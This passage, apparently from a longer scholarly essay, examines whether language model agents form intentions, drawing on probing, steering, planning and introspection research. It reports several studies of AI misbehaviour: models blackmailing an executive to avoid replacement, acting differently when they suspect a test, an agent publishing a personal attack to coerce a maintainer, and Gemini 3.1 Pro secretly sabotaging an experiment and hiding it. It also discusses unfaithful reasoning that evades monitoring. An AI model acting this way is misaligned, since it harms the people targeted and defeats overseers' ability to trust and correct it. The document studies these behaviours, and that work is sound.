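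*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, similar experiment in which an agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a map towards a goal, one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Removing the door guarantees the clear path that the key was needed for, so this is close to a fixed-outcome test, and the agent mostly passed.

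But the agent still tended to move towards the key when it was useless. On the map without a door, 75% of the agent's mistaken moves took it towards the key. On another map with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A model might learn to associate threats with success in the same way, and then make threats that its goal did not require.

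The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to predict what was on each square of the map from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map would have been good moves on the map that the probe recovered. Many of the agent's failures may therefore come from a wrong idea of where things were rather than from the lack of an aim. This evidence is limited, because the real map generally predicted the agent's moves better than the recovered map did.

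The researchers used another probe to predict the agent's moves from its internal activity. After the agent finished reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was much less accurate for longer sequences of moves. To test whether the internal map influenced the agent's choices, the researchers replaced parts of the agent's activity with activity from maps where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's choices changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once. The researchers therefore leave open which internal states drive the agent's behaviour.

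Langosco and colleagues tried to measure how goal-directed a system is by comparing two explanations of its moves, one in which it is heading for a goal and one in which it is following a fixed rule with no goal. An agent that always walked to the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with a probability above 99.9%, because it was still pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. An agent that got stuck when its starting point changed scored about 7%.

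Arghal and colleagues describe several later measures and criticisms of them. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well a proposed set of preferences predicts what a system does. Everitt and colleagues (2025) take into account what the system can do, and find that goal-directedness in language models differs from good performance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that measures based on behaviour work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and situations with several agents. Bellot and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can learn only a limited amount about a system's goals when the system's model of the world is inaccurate. These measures are also of limited use for applying the means principle, because the terror bomber and the tactical bomber could both score very highly for pursuing the enemy's surrender, and their scores would not show which of them uses the civilians.

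### Threats as leverage

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, models came much closer to harming someone as a means. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it, and also learns something he wants to keep secret. According to *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the secret to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

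The scenario gave the models two possible motives: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new direction. When the researchers removed both, no model used the secret against the executive. Either motive alone led some models to behave harmfully.

This control shows that the models' conduct depended on whether they had something to gain from it. It removes the reason for wanting the outcome, so it falls slightly short of a fixed-outcome test, which would make the outcome certain. A stricter version would keep both motives but have the executive cancel the replacement for reasons of his own before the model acts. Another version could give the decision to a colleague, so that pressure on the executive would achieve nothing. A model that still threatened him in either version would not be using him as a means to avoid replacement.

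If the models aimed at anything about the executive, it was probably his compliance. A successful blackmailer never has to reveal the secret, so the executive's disgrace was not part of the plan. But the plan did depend on his involvement. That satisfies Quinn's version of the means principle if the threat harmed him, and McMahan's if the models also expected the threat to harm him.

### The role-play objection

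Critics can object that the models were only continuing a contrived story and were not pursuing anything. The scenario contains a secret, a deadline and a convenient victim, so anyone familiar with thrillers could guess what happens next.

Anthropic's later research supports part of this objection. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as its original training text suggested an AI would. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about well-behaved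 AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail in mind.

The control version of the experiment can't rule out the objection that the model was only writing a plausible story. A competent novelist would not have a character resort to blackmail with nothing at stake, so a model writing such a story would also stop when the motives disappeared. The fixed-outcome test has the same problem, because characters in stories drop their schemes when they get what they want, and a model trained on millions of stories can predict this. These experiments can therefore show that a system's conduct depends on whether it needs an outcome, but not that an intention produced the conduct.

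Still, the origin of a behaviour doesn't settle whether it has an aim. A man who learned from films that threats get results may intend the threats he makes. The effect of the AI's name is harder to reconcile with the view that the network itself has a stable aim, since the name doesn't affect what the model stands to gain. It is easier to explain if the aim belongs to the character the network is playing, though it is disputed whether a character's intentions could break a moral rule.

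Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the scenario was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If it blackmailed people because it recognised the scenario as fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the second group. The comparison is not decisive, because a model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks it is being observed, and its stated conclusion may not reflect what influenced it.

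Researchers have also studied agents that conceal a crime to serve their employer rather than to ensure their own survival. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments set the model against people defending the company's legitimate interests. The study instead gives agents goals that serve a company but conflict with ethical norms, and it also finds a gap in their alignment training.

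At least one incident happened outside a laboratory, in a scenario no researcher had written. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent could still have been acting out a role, but the article was public and attacked a real person.

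### How later models behave

heise online reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's evaluation. The way Anthropic achieved this matters for interpreting the result. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, one of them on blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant never faced a dilemma of its own and only advised users about theirs.

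Good behavior on a familiar test is weak evidence of good behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but it had trained on similar scenarios. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, the owner of a failing company asks an agent for help with messages and files that would hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 complied with most of his requests in one run. In another, it recognised the problem and refused to send a misleading notice to investors. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors without the owner's knowledge. We could predict very little of this behaviour by attributing one fixed aim to the model, because its conduct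 varied so much within a single scenario.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent in a simulation where an AI agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. It interfered with the experiment in 19 out of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the ten other models never did so in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these figures, because they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to be good evidence that suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

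In one of the runs where the model did not mention a test, its written reasoning resembles the planning that Bratman describes. It considered cancelling the experiment, predicted that its colleagues would notice and restart it, and looked for a less visible method. It then replaced a file so that the experiment would appear to succeed while changing nothing. It rejected cancellation because that would not have achieved its purpose, and the method it chose relied on its colleagues not knowing what it had done. If this reasoning led to the action, the model deceived them as a means. Lynch et al. treat such reasoning with caution, because what a model writes before it acts may not reflect the process that produced the action.

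## Searches for plans inside language models

Researchers can examine a model's computation as well as what it writes. As a language model processes a text, it computes numbers for each token, called internal states or activations. An experimenter can record all of them, change some and run the model again on the same text.

### Reading a state and altering it

Researchers can read activations with probes, as Arghal and colleagues did to recover an agent's map. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known example in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes then predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

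This result shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

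Researchers can test whether the rest of the network depends on a state by altering it. They can set the state to zero, strengthen it, or replace it with a state from another run. If the output changes as their interpretation predicts, the state helps cause the output. A correlation can't establish this, because the probe may be detecting a by-product of the actual cause.

Many researchers first train a second network to describe the activations as a set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each represents one concept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A feature for bridges in general would have done the same, so researchers also checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced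 its strongest responses. When they amplified the feature, the model turned every conversation to the bridge, even when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers still debate whether such tools find a model's real features or sometimes only statistical artefacts.

### States that represent a task

If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "big, small", followed by "up", a language model will probably answer "down". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the state inside the model that represents the task in such examples. They focused on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another.

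For each head, they averaged its output over many prompts that demonstrated the same task. They then scrambled the pairs in new prompts, so that the examples no longer revealed the task, and inserted one head's average output at a time:

effect of a head = P(correct answer with its average output inserted) − P(correct answer without it)

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), they chose the ten heads with the largest average effect across all tasks. They added together those heads' average outputs for one task, and called the sum that task's function vector. They inserted it about a third of the way through the layers, both in prompts with scrambled examples and in prompts with no examples at all. These are the average rates of correct answers over six tasks, such as giving opposites, naming capitals and translating into French:

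| Model | Scrambled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten good examples, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

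The vectors had much less effect in late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than simply making certain words more likely. In this respect it resembles an instruction. But the dial on a washing machine also selects a procedure, and these experiments didn't require the model to prepare for an outcome several steps away.

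### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", since a comparison is a natural way to introduce a rabbit into a poem about hunger.

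When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended with "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to the ending changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Steering the model towards "green" changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. When they injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

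So a state that represented the ending affected the steps towards it, which is a small instance of guidance. But some of the successes look odd if the state was part of a plan to rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model with the "green" injection wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. A poet who noticed this would look for another word, because the ending was only a means to a rhyme. The comparison is a little unfair, since a strong injection may overwhelm a check that normally works.

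Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the model didn't always make them. Their diagrams describe an imperfect copy of the model, which they built from features, and they found the resulting explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their experiments altering the original model are therefore better evidence than the diagrams.

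### Mixed results in other models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have a state that causes it to produce a particular word later, which they call forward planning. The same state must make it produce earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. A model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas might represent "Austin" early without meeting the second condition, because it would write "is" before the answer whatever the capital was.

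One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first. Only the largest model did so reliably. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold often made the models that had failed write "an".

The results for couplets were mostly negative. When the researchers swapped the features for one rhyme with those for another, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. They also tested whether the rest of the line prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the line's last word and steered the model towards that rhyme while it finished the line again. The model produced the rhyme about as often from its original line as from the altered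 one. In a minority of poems, the larger models did seem to prepare for short phrases, such as "in the night".

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report backward planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen-3 models. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single position. When the first line of one couplet ended in "brick", Gemma 2 9B ended the second with "every trick". After they steered it towards words like "rain", it favoured "sun and rain".

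Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model complete what was left. Every model produced the right type of rhyme more often than chance, so something in the remaining words indicated the rhyme. Lines written under steering indicated the new rhyme about as well.

Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which could hide a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the push, so even a slight contribution would count. Both groups found more planning in larger models. Most plausibly, models of this size often prepare a little for a rhyme but seldom build a whole line around it.

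### Plans in agents trained by reward

Better evidence of elaborate plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from reward, without being given an explicit model of the game to plan with.

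Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the agent's internal states, which way it would next push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets before the agent made the moves. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the agent first formed an appealing but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. Altering the internal states changed what the agent did.

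Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another agent of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They located the plan in 59 of the network's channels, each of which holds one number for every square. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. When the researchers rewrote the channels for box movements, the agent made a different move that they had chosen in 86.3% of cases. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can form.

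Training by reward can therefore produce a network that plans internally, not just one that repeats what worked before. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why such training might also encourage planning in language models. In ordinary text-prediction training, the model is given the correct next word even when it predicted the wrong one, so there is little penalty for planning a sentence badly. But a model that learns from the results of its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes.

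### Five features of intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has compared function vectors and the "rabbit" state with human intentions. The abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page describes the result as mixed, and he explains it in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode. He uses five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

- Direction of action: a belief that there is beer in the fridge should match the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there should change the fridge.
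- Distance in time: people intend to snap their fingers now, and also to retire in thirty years.
- Abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact movement, while a graduate may intend only to get a well-paid job.
- Commitment: an intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: an intention leads to further intentions about the means and rules out conflicting ones, as in Bratman's theory.

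Both types of state appear to direct action, since each makes the model do what the state represents. Williams also thinks they vary in distance and abstraction, though how much is unclear. The task of finding opposites can apply to any number of words, while the model has to hold "rabbit" for only one line of verse before writing it.

The evidence of planning is stronger for "rabbit" than for function vectors, because Todd and colleagues did not study how such states constrain one another. In the carrot poem, features for the required rhyme activated "rabbit" and "habit", much as adopting an end leads a person to consider means. "Rabbit" then influenced the choice of the words before it in the line.

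### Whether the model settles on an ending

Williams considers commitment the weakest match, because intentions, unlike desires, are supposed to rule out their rivals. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and both seem to have influenced the line. Sampling adds to the problem by leaving the choice of each word partly to chance. Williams imagines the same model ending the line with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another word in the rest. He argues that the model biases the outcome without committing to it. He allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles the choice, but suspects that the difficulty comes from an architecture in which many features are always active together.

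Sampling is the less serious part of this objection. An operator can set the software to always choose the most probable word, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the carrot poem. The line is then the same every time, although "habit" is still active but isn't chosen. A random choice can also lead to a commitment. A man who can't decide between two restaurants can toss a coin, and once it lands, he intends to go to the winning restaurant.

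A model with several rival options at the line break could also still count as planning, if it settles on one of them later. People have several options in mind before they decide, too. But it is hard to find anything in the model that corresponds to the decision, after which the rival options stop competing.

The text a language-model agent has already written can play this role. Suppose the records agent is 60% likely to plan the engineer's dismissal and 40% likely to ask for a later deadline. Sampling picks the dismissal, and the agent writes it into its notes. Every later step then starts from a text that contains only that plan. Those steps can work out how to approach the manager and put off tasks that would interfere. Sampling has thus selected one option and excluded the rest, which Williams says the internal state fails to do.

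The notes provide lasting commitment only if the agent follows them in later steps. If the agent has a 2% chance of abandoning the plan at each step, the probability that it is still following the plan after 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A committed agent would have to be much less likely to abandon the plan, or tend to return to it after a lapse.

A written plan may also have no effect on what the agent does. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Writing out reasoning does not always improve results, either. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports that it greatly improved three models' results on one set of mathematics problems but made all three worse on a set of science questions. Editing the plan, as in the test for practical knowledge, would show whether it affects what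 the agent does.

If it does, the commitment belongs to the whole agent, including its notes, rather than to any single state inside the network. This is enough for the means principle, which applies to agents. Similarly, an assassin with a failing memory who relies on a notebook is still committed to the killing.

A neural network can also settle a conflict internally. In the Sokoban agent, when two parts of a plan are incompatible, the stronger suppresses the weaker. But that network carries its internal states over from one move to the next, and nobody has established that language models have a similar mechanism for their plans.

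### What the states are for

Williams also asks whether directing action is the function of these states or just something they do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. On a common philosophical view, only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals' ancestors survive and so partly explains why animals have hearts today. By the same reasoning, the "rabbit" state has the function of directing action only if training preserved it because it directed action.

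The answer may depend on the type of training. In the first stage, a language model predicts the next word of existing texts and writes nothing itself. A "rabbit" state would help it predict "like" there, as a forecast of how a poet's line will end. When the model later writes a poem, the same state helps to produce the ending, but this could be a side effect of its usefulness as a forecast. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens a state because of what the state makes the model write. Williams therefore suggests that such states may have the function of directing action in some models, and may direct action without having that function in others.

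Claude 3.5 Haiku went through more than one type of training, and the rhyming study didn't separate their effects. Maar and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training and found signs of planning in both, though they were generally stronger afterwards. Text prediction therefore seems to be enough to produce states that play the causal role. It is still an open question whether later training gives those states a new function.

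A state that is active while a model is still reading a user's prompt may only describe the text, because the model isn't writing anything yet. The "rabbit" state appears at the line break, just before the model starts to write, and could be both a forecast and a plan.

The means principle probably does not depend on this history. Suppose a brain injury gives a man an internal state that makes him hunt his neighbour, try new methods when one fails and stop when she is dead. He is aiming at her death, even though nothing selected the state for that purpose. If what matters is that the state guides his behaviour, its present causal role is enough. History may still be needed to explain what counts as a mistake. When the model activates "rabbit" but then writes "habit", either a forecast was false or a plan failed, and the causal facts about one poem may not determine which.

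### Why internal findings need behaviour

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method that counts a state as an intention only if it doesn't also meet the criteria for a belief or a desire. The "rabbit" state is an awkward case for this method because it may work like a belief when the model reads a poem and like an intention when it writes one.

Researchers also rely on behaviour earlier, when they decide what a state represents. For example, they label a feature "rabbit" because of the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features they found seem simply to represent the planned word, and aren't specific to planning. Whether such a feature is part of a plan depends on when it becomes active and what it then causes.

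So a feature for "the engineer's dismissal" would not by itself show that the agent was planning it, but internal evidence could still help. An observer who sees the agent send the diagnosis may not be able to tell whether it wanted the engineer dismissed or was following a reporting rule. Suppressing the agent's representation of the dismissal while leaving the rule in place could help distinguish the two explanations. But experimenters would still need to observe the agent's behaviour to work out what they had suppressed and whether it mattered.

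### From a rhyme to a harm

The plan in the carrot poem covers one line and ends with a word that the model writes itself. To get the engineer dismissed, the records agent has to plan many steps toward an event in the world that someone else brings about. Evidence of the first kind of planning doesn't establish the second. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions relied on different attention heads. Whether a model plans its rhymes may therefore not show whether it plans anything else, such as a dismissal.

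A hidden aim would also be harder to trace. In the rhyming study, researchers could start from the word "rabbit" and work backwards, but a harmful scheme may not produce any one word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a pattern of activity that corresponds to a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and tracing what caused that pattern. Their method allows this, though few researchers have tried it.

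Even a clear plan wouldn't be enough for the means principle, since the tactical bomber also has a plan. Researchers would have to compare the two versions of the records case. Suppose they found a state that represented the engineer's dismissal however the text described it, and that didn't respond to changes in the list of approvers alone. The state might well be active in both versions, because the agent foresees her dismissal in both. Suppressing it in the main case should stop the agent from sending the email, because the agent would no longer expect the email to win approval. In the variant, suppressing it shouldn't affect whether the agent goes ahead with the move.

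The researchers could then test for guidance. If the manager refused to dismiss her, the state should lead the agent to try something else, and it should stop having this effect once she approved the move. If they replaced this state with one for persuading her, the agent should write to her instead of the manager. They would also have to repeat the experiment with an agent that was only writing a story about an office, to see whether the state had the same effects when no real person was involved.

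A separate experiment could test whether the harm itself guided the agent. The researchers would suppress any state that represented what losing her job would do to her, but leave the state that represented her dismissal unchanged. If the agent still sent the email and pursued her dismissal in the same way, its representation of the harm probably wasn't steering it. The agent would still have used her, according to Quinn's version of the principle. If it had also predicted the harm before the researchers intervened, it would meet McMahan's version too, but not the strict version, which requires the agent to aim at the harm.

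## Tests of whether models can report their own aims

An investigator who finds no clear sign of a plan inside the network could ask the records agent why it sent the email. The agent may report the aim that guided it, or it may make up an explanation that fits the log. To tell these apart, researchers change something that influences a model's behaviour and check whether the model's explanation reflects the change.

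### Hints that models leave out

Many of these tests use hints. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favours one option. If the hint changes the answer, the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Early models often failed to report what influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whichever option the order of the answers favoured, but never mentioned the order in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

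*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended Chen and colleagues' test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers, so an investigator who read only the answers would miss most of them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

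Written reasoning can also present a model's steps in the wrong order. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model's working looked like an ordinary calculation, but an analysis of its internal states showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there. Similarly, the records agent might first decide to get the engineer dismissed and then write that company rules required it to report her diagnosis.

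Other researchers have tested whether the reasoning steps a model writes affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) counts a step as necessary if the model needs it to reach its answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, though only 24% were on a set of medical questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be accurate when a model needs it to perform well, but a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

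This gives some reason to trust the notes of an agent that needs them to work out a long plan. But models may need such notes less and less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports on tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in which, without visible reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Hidden computation can also serve an extra goal. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that giving Claude Opus 4.5 meaningless filler text to process before it answered helped it satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without doing worse on its main task.

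### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report something found only in their internal states, unlike a hint, which anyone can read in the prompt. To get a state for "bread", he recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that he would plant a "thought" in its network on half the trials, added the state to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

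A model that has written about bread can infer from its text that something pushed it towards bread, but so can any reader. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting a planted thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. With the best choice of layer and strength for planting the thought, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the nine released models he tested claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without one. Planting a thought did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance.

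### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intention more directly. Claude reads a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and has to say what word it thinks of. The experimenter writes Claude's answer for it, for example "bread". The user then asks whether Claude meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

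Lindsey then inserted the state for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, the reason was so odd that the model withdrew its claim. Lindsey did not count such answers as disowning the word.

He used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

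| State planted | When | Effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Usually calls the word an accident |
| The matching word | While it reads the sentence | Accepts the word as intended more often |
| An unrelated word | While it reads the sentence | Less effect than the matching word |
| The matching word | While it reads the user's question | No similar effect |

Planting an unrelated state did not make the model accept the word "bread", so the effect does not come from just any disturbance. Planting the related state during the user's question also failed, although it should have worked if the state merely made the word seem familiar at that point. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on a state from before the word appeared, and not just on whether the word fits the conversation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed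 smaller ones.

Planting a state had the strongest effect slightly over halfway through the network. It had no effect two-thirds of the way through, the depth that worked best for detecting planted thoughts. This suggests that models have several narrow abilities rather than a general ability to inspect themselves. Lindsey calls the capacity for introspection highly unreliable. He also notes that he used only one or a few prompts per experiment, that models never encounter planted states in training, and that a state for "bread" may have other meanings for the model.

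*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model tends to select a topic before it writes anything. The researchers started its answer with "Haggis is" and had it report afterwards whether someone else had written that opening. Across five topics, the probability that it correctly reported that someone else had ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored states for the user's request with states from a request to describe haggis, or the matching topic in the other cases. The probability of a correct report fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

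Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, replacing the stored states could make it disown words it had written. Either swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it assessed where the opening came from. The model therefore seems to make this comparison only when it has to report on itself.

### Noticing that something is odd

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and concluded that the models notice something unusual and then guess what the planted thought is. With the most favourable layers, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 53.9% of trials, but it never identified the concept in more than 13.9%. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

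Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its internal states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as planted thoughts too. Even when the models had a separate answer for manipulated prompts, they couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an altered internal state. Singh and colleagues think the models may be reporting only a general sense that something is irregular.

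A model may also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that normally denied that a concept had been planted in it, although its internal states registered the planting. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of plantings it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts had been planted. Lederman and Mahowald object that planting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model recognises it as planted.

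These criticisms are less damaging to the experiment on unintended words. An unrelated planted state is also irregular, yet it had less effect than the matching one, so a general sense of irregularity can't fully explain the result. But the model only has to detect a match between a word and an earlier state, which it could do without understanding that state as an intention.

### States a model can put into words

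A model might be unable to report some of its aims. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that Claude can put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain does most of its work automatically, and people become aware of information when it enters a "workspace" that many parts of the brain can use.

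Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts, because a state might lead to a word in one context without being generally available for report. It then ranks the words the model is disposed to produce, even if it produces none of them.

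The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that reportable states account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activity. They describe an experiment in which Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the reportable state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French but went on writing in Spanish, so its report and its conduct depended on different states. Dehaene and colleagues add that a model's account of how it does addition has little to do with how it gets the result.

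More deliberate reasoning seems to use the reportable states. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens picked up 9 and then 7. The model still wrote fluently when researchers suppressed these states, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. An aim that takes some working out, such as removing an engineer by way of her manager, would therefore probably involve states that the agent could report, though a habit left over from training might not.

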